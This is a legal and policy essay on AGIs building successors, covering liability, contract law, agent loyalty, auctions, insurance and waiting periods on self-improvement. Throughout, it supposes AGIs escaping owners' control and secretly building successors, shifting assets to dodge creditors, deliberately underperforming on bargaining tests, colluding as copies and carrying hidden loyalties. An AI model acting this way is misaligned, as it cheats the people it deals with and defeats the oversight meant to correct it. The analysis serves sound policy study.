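Under present law, if a company's AI system builds a successor, the successor is probably the company's property, and the company is responsible for what it does. The position is less clear if nobody controls the system that built it. A bill introduced in the Ohio Legislature defines an AI system's owner as a natural person, corporation or other legally recognised entity that creates, controls, deploys or operates it. An AI system can't be an owner under this definition. If an AGI escapes its owner's control and builds another in secret, the second may have no owner unless a court decides that whoever owned the first AGI also created the second.

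If AGIs were legal persons, the answer would depend on whether the successor was one too. If it wasn't, it would presumably be its maker's property, and a contract it negotiated would bind its maker. If the successor was a person, company law offers the closest comparison. A parent company normally doesn't have to pay its subsidiary's debts, even if it owns all the shares and chooses the directors. The House of Lords established the underlying principle in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), when it refused to make a bootmaker personally liable for the debts of a company he almost entirely owned.

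Suppose an AGI with $100 million gives a successor $1 million, and the successor signs contracts that leave it owing $50 million. Under the rule for subsidiaries, the creditors can collect only the successor's $1 million, and the AGI that made it keeps the other $99 million. Banks that lend to small subsidiaries often ask the parent company for a guarantee. People who contract with a successor could ask its maker for the same, but someone the successor injures would have had no chance to ask beforehand.

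Courts sometimes make the parent pay anyway, for instance when it has mixed its money with the subsidiary's or left the subsidiary with far too little capital for its business. English courts are much less willing to do this than American courts. In both countries, the victim has to sue and prove the abuse, which would be hard if the maker kept immaculate accounts.

If an AGI builds a successor that physically injures someone, the AGI may be more like a manufacturer than a parent company. A manufacturer often has to compensate people injured by its defective products, even if it wasn't careless. An AGI chooses its successor's goals and abilities as a manufacturer chooses a product's design, so it seems reasonable to hold the AGI liable for the successor's defects. But this kind of liability generally doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who had merely signed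 a bad contract.

Liability is harder to enforce in longer chains. If one AGI builds a second, which builds a third, the first may have no money left by the time the third does harm. Making every earlier AGI in the chain liable would give each one a reason to be careful about the AGI it builds. But an AGI with nothing to lose would ignore the threat of liability, as a bankrupt company might.

### Could a maker escape its debts?

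An AGI that owes money might move its assets into a successor and leave its creditors with nothing to collect. Existing law covers simple cases of this. English and American courts can undo a transfer that a debtor made to put property beyond its creditors' reach. American courts can also undo a transfer made for much less than the property was worth if it left the debtor unable to pay its debts, even if the debtor had no bad intentions.

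An AGI's most valuable asset may be its skill, which it can give to a successor without losing it. Suppose an AGI owes 50, has 20 in cash, and could earn 60 by continuing to work. It spends the 20 on building a successor, recommends the successor to its customers, and stops working. The successor earns the 60, and the creditors get nothing. The AGI spent the cash on real research and the customers moved by choice, so a court may find no transfer to undo. American courts sometimes make a new business pay an old one's debts if the new business is a "mere continuation" of the old one, but a successor with a new design and much greater abilities could argue that it is not a continuation.

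A human debtor has to live with the consequences of bankruptcy. An AGI whose successor shares its goals might not mind going bankrupt or being deleted, because the successor could use the money to serve those goals just as well. To deter such an AGI, penalties would have to reach the money it passed to its successor.

Companies have also tried moving their debts instead of their assets. In 2021, Johnson & Johnson put its liabilities for talcum powder, which tens of thousands of people said had given them cancer, into a new subsidiary that filed for bankruptcy two days later. An American appeals court ordered the bankruptcy dismissed in 2023, because the parent had promised the subsidiary so much money that it was not in financial distress. An AGI could try moving its debts to a newly built agent in the same way, but promise that agent less money.

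### One party or a thousand?

Suppose one copy of an AGI promises a customer that the AGI won't supply any competitors, and another copy then sells to a competitor. The sale breaks the contract only if the copies count as one party. If they are separate parties, the customer may also find that the copy that made the promise no longer exists. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker. That description fits the copies when they start running, but less well once their goals diverge.

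Whether the law treats a parent company and its subsidiary as one entity depends on the issue. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary count as one enterprise under the main federal law against price-fixing, so they can't illegally conspire with each other. But they remain separate when a creditor of the subsidiary wants the parent to pay. If the law treated AGIs the same way, the AGI in the earlier two-shop example could keep prices high at both shops and let one go bankrupt without endangering the other.

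Registration would settle some of this. A company stays the same party when its staff and shareholders change, because its identity comes from an entry in a register. An AGI could likewise have one registered identity, with every copy acting as its agent. *How to Count AIs* proposed corporations run by AIs partly to solve this problem. A successor could take over the same registered identity along with its debts, or register separately and start with none. An AGI with large debts would prefer its successor to register separately, so someone else would need to decide which of the two happens.

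### Who may authorise new ones?

Anyone can set up a subsidiary within days for a small fee, and a parent company can have hundreds. If AGIs had the same freedom, they could create legal persons as fast as they could complete the forms. AI Frontiers warns that if AI systems could vote, a single company might create enough of them to gain undue influence, though it favors banning AI voting rather than all legal status for AI systems.

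Salib and Goldstein would give AGIs no right to reproduce or improve themselves. Copying an AI is so easy that AGIs could soon greatly outnumber people, and if the copies worked together, they might no longer need peaceful trade. Rapid self-improvement would also make humans doubt that peace could last, giving them a reason to attack first. A rule against self-improvement would have to cover building successors, or an AGI could leave itself unchanged and put every improvement into a new system.

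A government could partly enforce a rule that new AGIs need authorisation by refusing to recognise unauthorised ones, which then couldn't own anything or sue. A maker that wanted its successor to do business would therefore have a reason to ask permission. But an authorised AGI could sign the contracts itself and have an unauthorised successor do the bargaining without the customer knowing. AI may also soon replace the human officials who check applications. Kolt expects AI agents to help write, interpret and administer the law, so AGIs could eventually decide which new AGIs other AGIs may build.

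## Would contract law protect the weaker party?

People who make a bad bargain with an AGI, or with a company that uses one, can ask a court to cancel the contract. Courts cancel some contracts, but not merely because one side was cleverer or better informed.

The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). Early on 19 February 1815, a New Orleans merchant named Hector Organ learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. He went straight to a trader with whom he had been bargaining over 111 barrels of tobacco, and who had not yet heard. The trader asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ bought the tobacco for about $7,500 without mentioning the treaty, and its value then rose by 30% to 50%. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled that Organ had no duty to share the news, but that neither side may do anything "tending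 to impose upon the other". He ordered a new trial to decide whether Organ had done so.

Organ's lawyer had mocked his opponents for wanting a "romantic equality". He argued that people never know exactly the same facts or draw the same inferences from them. An AGI's advantage might lie mostly in its inferences. It could read the same newspapers as everyone else and reach much better conclusions, and Marshall's ruling would not oblige it to share them.

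### A contract with nothing hidden

Suppose a shop owner signs a ten-year contract to buy coffee machines from a supplier whose AGI drafted the contract. The shop sells the machines for $100 each and has running costs of $30,000 a year. Other suppliers charge $60 a machine. The contract has four main terms.

1. The shop pays $55 a machine for all ten years.
2. It buys coffee machines from nobody else.
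3. Each year it orders at least 90% as many machines as in its best year so far.
4. It can leave early by paying half the price of the minimum orders for the remaining years.

The terms fit on one page, and the owner understands all of them. The AGI has worked out from public data that these machines will come into fashion and then go out again, but it doesn't tell the owner, who doesn't ask.

The shop sells 1,000 machines in the first year, 1,500 in the second, 2,000 in each of the next two, and 800 a year after that. It makes $172,500 in the first four years. From the fifth year, it has to order 1,800 machines a year for $99,000, but it sells only 800 of them, for $80,000. If the rest are worthless, the shop loses $49,000 a year after running costs. Staying for the last six years costs $294,000, slightly less than the $297,000 it would cost to leave.

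The terms are ruinous only in combination. Without the second term, the owner could have bought the extra machines elsewhere during the boom, which would have kept the minimum order at 900. Without the third, the shop would order 800 machines a year and still make $6,000. If leaving were free, the owner would leave after the fourth year. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an exit fee that is out of all proportion to the other side's loss, but if each machine costs the supplier $27.50, this fee exactly equals the profit the supplier would lose.

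The supplier is an ordinary company, so the example doesn't depend on whether an AGI can itself be a party to a contract.

### Five grounds for cancelling it

**Incapacity.** Section 15 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts protects people whose mental illness kept them from understanding a contract. It also protects those who understood it but couldn't act reasonably, if the other side had reason to know of their condition. Casebriefs' *Ortelere v. Teachers Retirement Bd* summarises a leading case from 1969. A 60-year-old teacher who had suffered a nervous breakdown chose a pension that paid the most during her lifetime and left nothing for her husband, who had given up his job to care for her. New York's highest court allowed him to challenge the choice after her death. Section 15 wouldn't protect the shop owner, who has no such illness.

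**Misrepresentation.** A party can usually cancel a contract that it signed because of a false statement about something important. The AGI's statements were all true, but an opinion could also have given the owner grounds to cancel. In *Vokes v. Arthur Murray* (1968), a Florida dance studio persuaded a 51-year-old widow that she had great promise as a dancer, and she bought 2,302 hours of lessons for about $31,000. Praise is normally treated as opinion, but the court held that an opinion can count as a statement of fact if the speaker knows much more about the subject than the listener. If the AGI had told the owner that the contract would suit a shop like this one, the owner would have a good case.

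**Mistake.** In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), a Michigan court let the sellers of a cow back out of the deal because both sides had wrongly believed she couldn't breed. The agreed price was about $80, but she was pregnant and worth at least $750. In the shop owner's case, only one side was mistaken. Open Casebook's *Avoidance of Contract / Defects in the Bargaining Process* reprints the Restatement's rule on one-sided mistakes, which can allow a party to cancel if the other side had reason to know of the mistake. The AGI probably knew that the owner expected steadier sales, but the Restatement doesn't count a wrong prediction about the future as a mistake. People who sign knowing that their knowledge is limited also bear the risk of being wrong, and every shopkeeper knows that fashions change.

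**Undue influence** is unfair persuasion by someone who dominates the other party, or whom the other party reasonably trusts to look after their interests. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), an elderly English farmer mortgaged his home to support his son's failing company, relying on advice from the bank, which stood to benefit. The Court of Appeal cancelled the mortgage. Lord Denning wanted to go further and protect anyone whose bargaining power was badly impaired by need, ignorance or infirmity, if they had agreed to very unfair terms under pressure. The House of Lords rejected this general principle in 1985. The shop owner had no reason to trust the supplier's AGI, but would have a stronger case if it had advised the shop on business for years.

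**Unconscionability.** In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), a store in Washington sold furniture on credit to a mother of seven who lived on welfare. Its contracts spread each payment over everything she had bought there, so she owned none of it until she had paid for it all. When she fell behind after buying a stereo, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. The appeals court ruled that judges could refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts, and sent the case back for them to consider whether these contracts were unconscionable.

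Most American courts now look for both procedural and substantive unconscionability. The first concerns how the parties reached the agreement and whether the weaker one had a meaningful choice. The second concerns whether the terms are unreasonably one-sided.

The shop owner had a choice of suppliers and a contract in plain English, so the owner probably can't prove the procedural half. The substantive half isn't much easier to prove, because minimum orders and exit fees are common in business and the owner got a real discount. Courts also have to judge the contract as it stood at signing, when only the AGI could see that it was dangerous. According to its official comment, the American rule is meant to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to undo the effects of superior bargaining power.

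This is still the owner's best argument. An AGI that chose the four terms because it foresaw how they would work together has arguably caused an unfair surprise. But the owner would have to prove that the AGI chose them for that reason, and courts rarely excuse a business from a contract it has read.

### Whose knowledge counts?

Several of these arguments depend on what the supplier knew, but perhaps no human at the company saw the AGI's forecast. Courts have only begun to consider what a party knows when a machine makes its contracts.

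The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed most of the exchange's orders. As a result, the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as at risk of defaulting on their loans and automatically bought the cryptocurrency Ether for them at the best price on offer.

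The seller was B2C2, a trading firm. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written its software and programmed it to ask for 10 bitcoins per Ether if it could not find enough other orders to calculate a price. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. B2C2 therefore received 3,092 bitcoins for Ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Four of the five judges held that Quoine had broken its contract with B2C2. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, knew. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They found that he hadn't.

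The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about the terms of the trades. The judges compared this with an English case from 2008, in which a company settled a claim for the wrong amount because an employee had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The settlement stood even though the other side had noticed the mistake and kept quiet. Under that rule, the shop owner's mistake about future sales wouldn't count even if everyone at the supplier had known of it.

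Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He pointed out that any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

Examining the programmer's state of mind makes sense for software that only follows instructions, but it works badly for an AGI, because its human developers would know nothing about its plans for one coffee shop. If another AGI had built it, its programmer wouldn't be a person. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

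If courts counted only what humans know, a company could gain an advantage by never asking its AGI what it had foreseen. The Singapore Court of Appeal has said that deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. That rule would apply to a manager who suspected a trap and chose not to ask, but not to one who suspected nothing.

Legislation has so far dealt mainly with whether automated contracts are binding. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts* is a typical American state law on contracts between programs. The Arizona Legislature's *Automated transaction contracts* leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so the five grounds for cancelling still apply. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that today's AI shopping agents can probably bind their users under such laws. Most of these laws also let a person cancel after a mistake,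 such as ordering 100 of something instead of 10, if the other side's program gave them no chance to correct it, but they don't let a person cancel just because they regret the deal.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template for national legislation from the United Nations commission on trade law. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it treats an automated system's actions as those of the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. If the shop's own AI had accepted the ten-year contract, the owner couldn't get out of it by arguing that no human would have accepted.

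The model law includes an exception for surprises. A party can't rely on something the other side's system did if the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. Quoine's customers might have had a better chance under this rule, but a court would still have to decide whether B2C2 knew anything when its software made the trades. UNCITRAL's rule on attribution covers a machine's actions but doesn't mention its knowledge. The model law has no legal force until a country adopts it.

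### Could an ordinary adult count as incapable?

A court could avoid deciding what the AGI knew by finding that the shop owner lacked the capacity to make the contract. Section 15 doesn't cover healthy adults, but a lawyer could help humans by repurposing Linarelli's point that the law judges capacity by conduct. LexPlug's *Farnum v. Silvano* describes a Massachusetts case in which the court required a contracting party to understand a deal's consequences as well as the deal itself. The shop owner understood all four terms but not their combined effect.

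But this argument would make nearly everyone incapable. *Contracts—Issue of Formation—Defense of Lack of Mental Capacity*, a North Carolina jury instruction from the UNC School of Government, lets the other side hold an incapable person to a contract only if, among other things, it had no reason to know of the incapacity. An AGI would nearly always know that it was dealing with a human, so people could cancel almost any contract with an AGI, including fair ones that had turned out badly.

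A right to cancel contracts at will would make people less attractive customers. Suppose an AGI agrees to sell a baker a tonne of flour next year for $400, when the market price is equally likely to be $300 or $500. A baker who can cancel at will takes the flour if the price rises to $500 and cancels if it falls to $300. The AGI loses $100 half the time and never gains, so it would charge $50 in advance or refuse to deal. A baker who wanted only a firm price would have to pay for a right to cancel that they didn't want.

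Rules like this already apply to children. McKendrick explains in *Incapacity* that English law binds children to contracts for necessaries and to employment contracts that benefit them, but lets them cancel some other kinds of contract. In *Nash v Inman* (1908), a tailor sold clothes on credit, including eleven fancy waistcoats, to a Cambridge student who was under 21, then the age of majority. The student already had plenty of clothes, so these were not necessaries and he didn't have to pay. The ruling gave tailors a good reason to refuse credit to students under 21.

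Contracting power includes the power to make a promise that others can rely on. If the law treated adults like children whenever they dealt with AGIs, it would protect them from bad bargains by taking much of that power away. An unhappy precedent is the rule in English and American law that for centuries prevented most married women from making contracts in their own names, which its defenders said protected them.

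A milder approach would let people keep their legal capacity to contract but make the stronger party justify the deal. Under a Singapore rule discussed in *Quoine*, someone can challenge a contract if the other side exploited their poverty and ignorance or another serious infirmity. The stronger party must then show that the contract was fair, just and reasonable. A court might one day treat an extreme capability gap as an infirmity, and the supplier would then have to justify the 90% rule. But Singapore's judges have deliberately kept this protection narrow so that businesses can predict which contracts will stand.

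### Consumer law

Consumer law protects a whole class of people without treating them as incapable. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms, a term doesn't bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the two sides' rights and obligations. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Radlinger* (2016) that judges must consider the cumulative effect of a contract's terms. A household that signed a contract like the coffee-machine one could therefore ask a court to strike out the minimum orders and the exit fee together.

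The shop owner could not, because the directive covers only people acting outside their trade. Some countries go further. Australia gives similar protection to businesses with fewer than 100 employees if they signed a standard-form contract.

That condition could become a serious weakness. The EU directive likewise applies only to terms that the parties did not negotiate individually. Legislators had in mind printed forms that no company would rewrite for one customer. An AGI could haggle over every clause with every customer at almost no cost, and give way on the ones that didn't matter. The company would have to prove that the negotiation was real, but the AGI would have a complete record of it. Courts also can't use the directive to review whether the price is fair, as long as the contract states it clearly.

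The EU's AI Act instead restricts what an AI system may do. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made and is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans protect businesspeople as well as consumers, and they remain in force as of late 2026.

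An AGI that wore the shop owner down with invented deadlines would risk breaking the first ban, but one that offered a clear contract without disclosing its forecast probably would not. Even if an AGI broke the ban, the Act punishes the company without cancelling the contract, so the owner would still need one of the ordinary grounds for cancelling it.

### AI on the weaker side

The same technology can help the weaker party. In *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, the law professor David Hoffman describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent by $6, days after she complained about laundry machines that had been broken for two years. She had ChatGPT write a letter that cited the city's rent rules and called the increase retaliation, and she got the machines fixed. A letter like that used to require a lawyer. Many people with good claims have never pursued them. Hoffman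 notes that fewer than 1% of Americans with certain health insurance plans appealed when their insurer refused to pay.

Hoffman doubts that consumers will keep the advantage. AI is good at attacking a precise rule, so he expects companies to make their grounds for refusing a claim vaguer, with phrases such as "reasonable wear and tear", while setting stricter deadlines and demanding more paperwork. A lawyer's letter used to show that the sender was serious. Now that anyone can produce one for nothing, companies will wait to see who actually files a complaint, and use their records to predict who will give up. The outcome will then depend on whether small-claims courts and regulators can handle the extra cases.

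He also expects courts to start assuming that everyone has AI help. That would hurt people who sign contracts unaided, since a judge could tell them that an AI would have spotted the problem. People also can't contest a loss they haven't noticed, and in Project Deal the employees with the weaker agents hardly noticed theirs.

AI would be much more useful to the shop owner before signing than afterwards. Any good model could have calculated what the 90% rule would cost if sales rose and then fell. It might not have predicted the fall, but it could have advised the owner to ask for a lower minimum.

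### Judges who cannot follow the terms

A judge has to understand what a term does before calling it one-sided. A judge could understand the coffee-machine contract in ten minutes, but an AGI could spread the same trap over thousands of clauses or use terms that nobody can check. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines telling an AI to make as much profit as the law allows. Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, some "simply beyond human comprehension".

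A court might find it easier to establish why an AGI included a contract term than why a human negotiator did. Nobody can replay a human's thoughts, but the court could order the supplier to hand over the AGI's forecasts and earlier drafts. If these showed that the AGI had added the 90% rule after predicting the slump, the owner's claim of unfair surprise would be much stronger. This would require the supplier to have kept the records and people to be able to read them.

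Judges could also ask an AI to explain the contract, and Kolt notes that some American federal judges already use AI to research and draft opinions. But he warns that most legal AI may rest on a handful of underlying models, which would spread the same biases and blind spots through the whole system. If the supplier's AGI could use the judge's model, it could test thousands of versions of the contract on that model and offer the shop owner only one that the model had rated fair.

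## What could narrow the gap or limit the harm?

Courts can help only after somebody has signed a bad contract. Other measures could work earlier. The argument that AI systems building their own successors would lead to a lasting loss of human power depends on five claims, and these measures could make one of them false.

### An equally good agent for everyone

If people had AI agents as capable as the AGIs they deal with, the AGIs would still bargain and contract better than humans, but would no longer get better terms. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, makes the economic case. Most people buy a home perhaps once a decade, often from someone with professional help. An agent that draws on millions of past transactions could give every buyer "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor". It could also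 bargain with many sellers at once and start months before its owner needs the deal.

The bargaining experiments support this, since the clearest price gaps appeared when a stronger model faced a weaker one from the same company. But Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligence, so they don't consider an opponent that keeps improving.

Some people may also get better agents than others. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent, having a good one and having many. A capable model needs connections to shops, banks and databases to be a capable agent, and the companies that control those connections can refuse to provide them. Shahidi and colleagues note that some platforms already use lawsuits and terms of service to keep outside agents away.

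Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency" as one remedy, which would entitle every citizen to an agent of sufficient quality. A government could supply the agent or subsidise private ones. They warn that relying on a single provider could weaken competition and make it hard to switch. Capping the strongest agents could hold back innovation, and redistributing computing power could take it from projects that benefit everyone.

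*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another remedy, credentials that let an agent deal only with others of similar ability, but says that a solution is "not likely to come easily". Such credentials would protect the owner of a weak agent from a strong one, but would also keep that owner from buying anything that only the strong agent's owner sells.

Keeping up could be expensive. Copying software costs almost nothing, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that prices could rise with the stakes if agents perform better with more computing power. Suppose a human and an AGI use agents to divide a surplus of 40 in proportion to the computing power each side uses. If each side chooses the spending that leaves it with the most, each spends 10, gets 20 and keeps 10, so half the surplus goes on computing. If the AGI then builds a successor that bargains ten times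 as effectively with the same computing power, and both sides adjust their spending, the AGI wins 91% of the surplus and the human keeps only about 0.33 after paying for computing.

Shahidi and colleagues doubt that the returns to better agents increase indefinitely. If the returns level off, a good agent protects its owner almost as well as the best one. Otherwise, people need each new generation of agents about as soon as it starts bargaining against them, and an independent AGI could keep its successor to itself.

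### Whose side is the agent on?

Someone who can't judge a deal will find it hard to judge the agent that made it. Suppose a user would pay up to 100 for a machine. One dealer charges 75. Another charges 90 and pays a commission to the company that runs the user's agent. The agent buys at 90. The user is happy to have paid less than 100, but a loyal agent would have saved another 15. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes this kind of conflict.

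Tests can miss it too. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* turns five duties of human agents (loyalty, keeping to one's authority, confidentiality, honesty and diligence) into events that a computer can check. Its loyalty check tests whether the agent accepted terms worse than its principal's limit. The agent that paid 90 would pass, although the benchmark reports the surplus separately.

*AI Agents and the Law* explains that a platform can make its shopping agent disloyal by giving it hidden instructions to favour certain sellers. A subtler way is to bias only the agent's choice of questions, as in the simulated test in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026). The agent might ask how quiet a machine should be, because the sponsor's is the quietest, and never ask about running costs. Even if the user answers honestly and the program that ranks the machines has no information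 about the sponsor, that program can still recommend the wrong one.

Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a prompt of about twenty words asking for a table removed the effect of sponsorship on recommendations in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. But a table comparing machines won't show running costs if nobody thought to include them, and an AGI that wanted to mislead its user could presumably find subtler ways to do it.

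The law could impose a duty of loyalty on AI agents. Human agents already owe their principals this duty, and Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes how AI agents can fail to meet that standard, for instance by using a client's confidential information for marketing. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), the duty does not currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, an agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose the conflict, remove it or refuse the job.

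This would make matched agents more trustworthy, but it would not restrain the AGI on the other side, which acts for someone else or for no one. It might also worsen unequal access. Shahidi and colleagues expect that companies may give agents away and earn the money back from advertising, so a strict ban on serving advertisers could leave poorer people with no agent.

Enforcing the duty is difficult because the user has to show that a better deal was available. Paying by results doesn't solve this, because an AI agent, as Shahidi and colleagues point out, gets no satisfaction from money and so lacks an estate agent's reason to work harder for a commission. A better check is to hire a second agent from another company and see whether it finds the dealer who charges 75. This works less well if one AGI built both agents, since they might share a hidden loyalty.

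### Handicapping the AGI

The "disability" that Linarelli raised would stop successors from bargaining better than humans, but someone would first have to define it. A law could cap an AGI's score on a bargaining test, for instance at half the surplus against a standard opponent. But an AGI that recognised the test could deliberately score lower, and a cap on price would not prevent unfair terms. Limiting what the AGI knows might be easier. The law could forbid it to look up a customer's past purchases, and inspectors could check which records it had opened, though it could still learn a lot from how the customer writes.

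Limiting the AGI's knowledge can either help buyers or just prevent deals. In the earlier example, if half the buyers will pay up to 100 and the other half up to 85, a seller who can't tell them apart charges everyone 85, which helps the buyers with the higher limit. If the limits are 100 and 70, the seller charges 100 and half the buyers don't buy. The restriction then destroys a fifth of the value that trade would have created, and no buyer gains.

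A company that handicaps its own negotiator gives up money on every deal, but it might do so if people refuse to deal with an unrestricted AGI. Suppose an unrestricted AGI takes 35 of a surplus of 40, while a handicapped one takes 20 and nobody refuses to deal with it. The company earns more with the handicapped AGI if more than 43% of customers would refuse to deal with the unrestricted one. But customers would have to know about the difference and believe it was real, and in Project Deal people hardly noticed which model was acting for them.

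Otherwise, governments would have to impose the handicap on all competitors at once, including foreign ones, and they may have incentives not to. Sharp and colleagues suggest that some states could export agents with weaker planning abilities and keep the best ones at home, which would widen the gap between countries.

A handicap on an AGI's bargaining also has to carry over to the AGIs it builds. An AGI has little reason to handicap its successor, and a rule written for one way of bargaining may not apply to a successor that bargains differently.

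### Rules that leave nothing to outwit

A market rule can work no matter how capable the AGI is, if negotiating skill doesn't affect the price. Suppose the owner of a small business would accept anything above $60,000, and three AGIs want to buy it. The business is worth $100,000 to the first, $95,000 to the second and $90,000 to the third. If the owner knows only about the first and negotiates badly, the price might be little more than $60,000.

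In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each AGI does best by bidding what the business is worth to it. The first AGI wins and pays $95,000, so the owner gets $35,000 of the $40,000 surplus without negotiating. A far more capable successor could not improve on that bid.

More copies are a bigger threat to the auction than more intelligence. If the first two bidders are copies that share a bank account, one doesn't bid and the price falls to $90,000. If all three are copies, the winner pays only the minimum the owner set in advance. The owner should therefore set a minimum well above $60,000, but a minimum of $101,000 would prevent a sale. Setting a good minimum takes some of the judgement that the auction otherwise makes unnecessary.

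Shahidi and colleagues think AI agents could make other rules of this kind practical. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described one in 1962 that can match job seekers with employers. Each job seeker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the best applicants they have seen and reject the rest, who apply to their next choice, until the applications stop. Job seekers can't gain by misstating their preferences, but employers sometimes can. Few markets use the method because people would have to rank so many options, but an agent could draw up the ranking from a plain-language description of what the person wants. The basic version treats pay as fixed, so it doesn't help with salary negotiations.

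Posted prices stop an AGI from charging each customer the most they would pay, but as with the restriction on knowledge, a price of 100 excludes the customer who could pay only 70. Standard terms let one careful reader protect everyone who signs. If a consumer group spends $100,000 checking a contract that a million people sign, the cost is 10 cents each. But one contract won't suit a million people equally well. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make customised products cheaper, and a rule requiring standard terms would give up part of that gain.

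Sellers may also find ways around such rules. Shahidi and colleagues note that the internet largely failed to even out prices, though many economists expected it to because it made prices so easy to compare. They also note that sellers may respond to capable shopping agents by making their prices more confusing.

### Deposits and insurance

The insurance and escrow that Linarelli had in mind for AGI parties would limit the harm by ensuring that people can collect what a court awards them, even if the AGI has moved its money to a successor. They would not stop an AGI from getting better terms.

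With escrow, a third party holds a deposit and pays it to the customer if the AGI breaks the contract. Suppose the AGI could gain 50 by cheating and the customer would catch it one time in four. The deposit must be more than 200 to make cheating unprofitable. At 5% interest, setting aside 200 for a year costs 10. If customers would catch a more capable successor only one time in twenty, the successor would have to deposit 1,000, at a cost of 50 a year. This exceeds the surplus of 40 from selling the machine, so the sale would no longer be worthwhile. Large deposits also favour rich sellers over small ones.

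Insurance spreads losses over many contracts and gives the insurer a reason to inspect the AGI. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American congressman Ro Khanna wants AI companies to have extensive liability insurance before they release a model. But insurers set prices using past claims, and a new successor has no claims history. Copies also make the risk harder to spread. If a thousand unrelated agents each have a 1% chance of a costly fault, the insurer can expect about ten claims. If they are all copies that share a single 1% chance of that fault, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of a thousand at once.

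Neither measure would help the owner of the coffee-machine shop, because the supplier kept every promise in the contract.

### Slowing the production of successors

A rule that humans must approve each new system would prevent AI systems from building successors without them. Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban models from improving themselves recursively, or changing their own objectives or shutdown controls, until safeguards exist and a federal agency approves. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and regulate the advanced chips that laboratories use. Control over chips matters because an AGI that already ignores its owner would probably ignore licensing rules too. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports on American and British bills that go further by seeking to ban superintelligent AI.

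Lawmakers would have to decide what counts as self-improvement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies have long used their models for routine work such as making chips run more efficiently, which is very different from a model building its successor without human involvement. He proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

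annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to check this. The company gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact model, and then uses that model only for safety testing until the waiting period ends. The hash fixes the date when the wait began, but somebody still has to watch what the company does with the model.

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. In November 2026, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its security against theft. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to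 January* (Rojas, 2026). As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026) gives the median estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
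| Waiting 14 days with every new model | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days with every new model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |

The six-week delay gains so little because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, and the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain.

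Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since they come from the same group's model.

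A few months would give people little time to learn how to bargain with a new generation of AGIs. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait inadequate and wants development to stop. Lifland wants a pause as soon as possible, then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown lasting many years.

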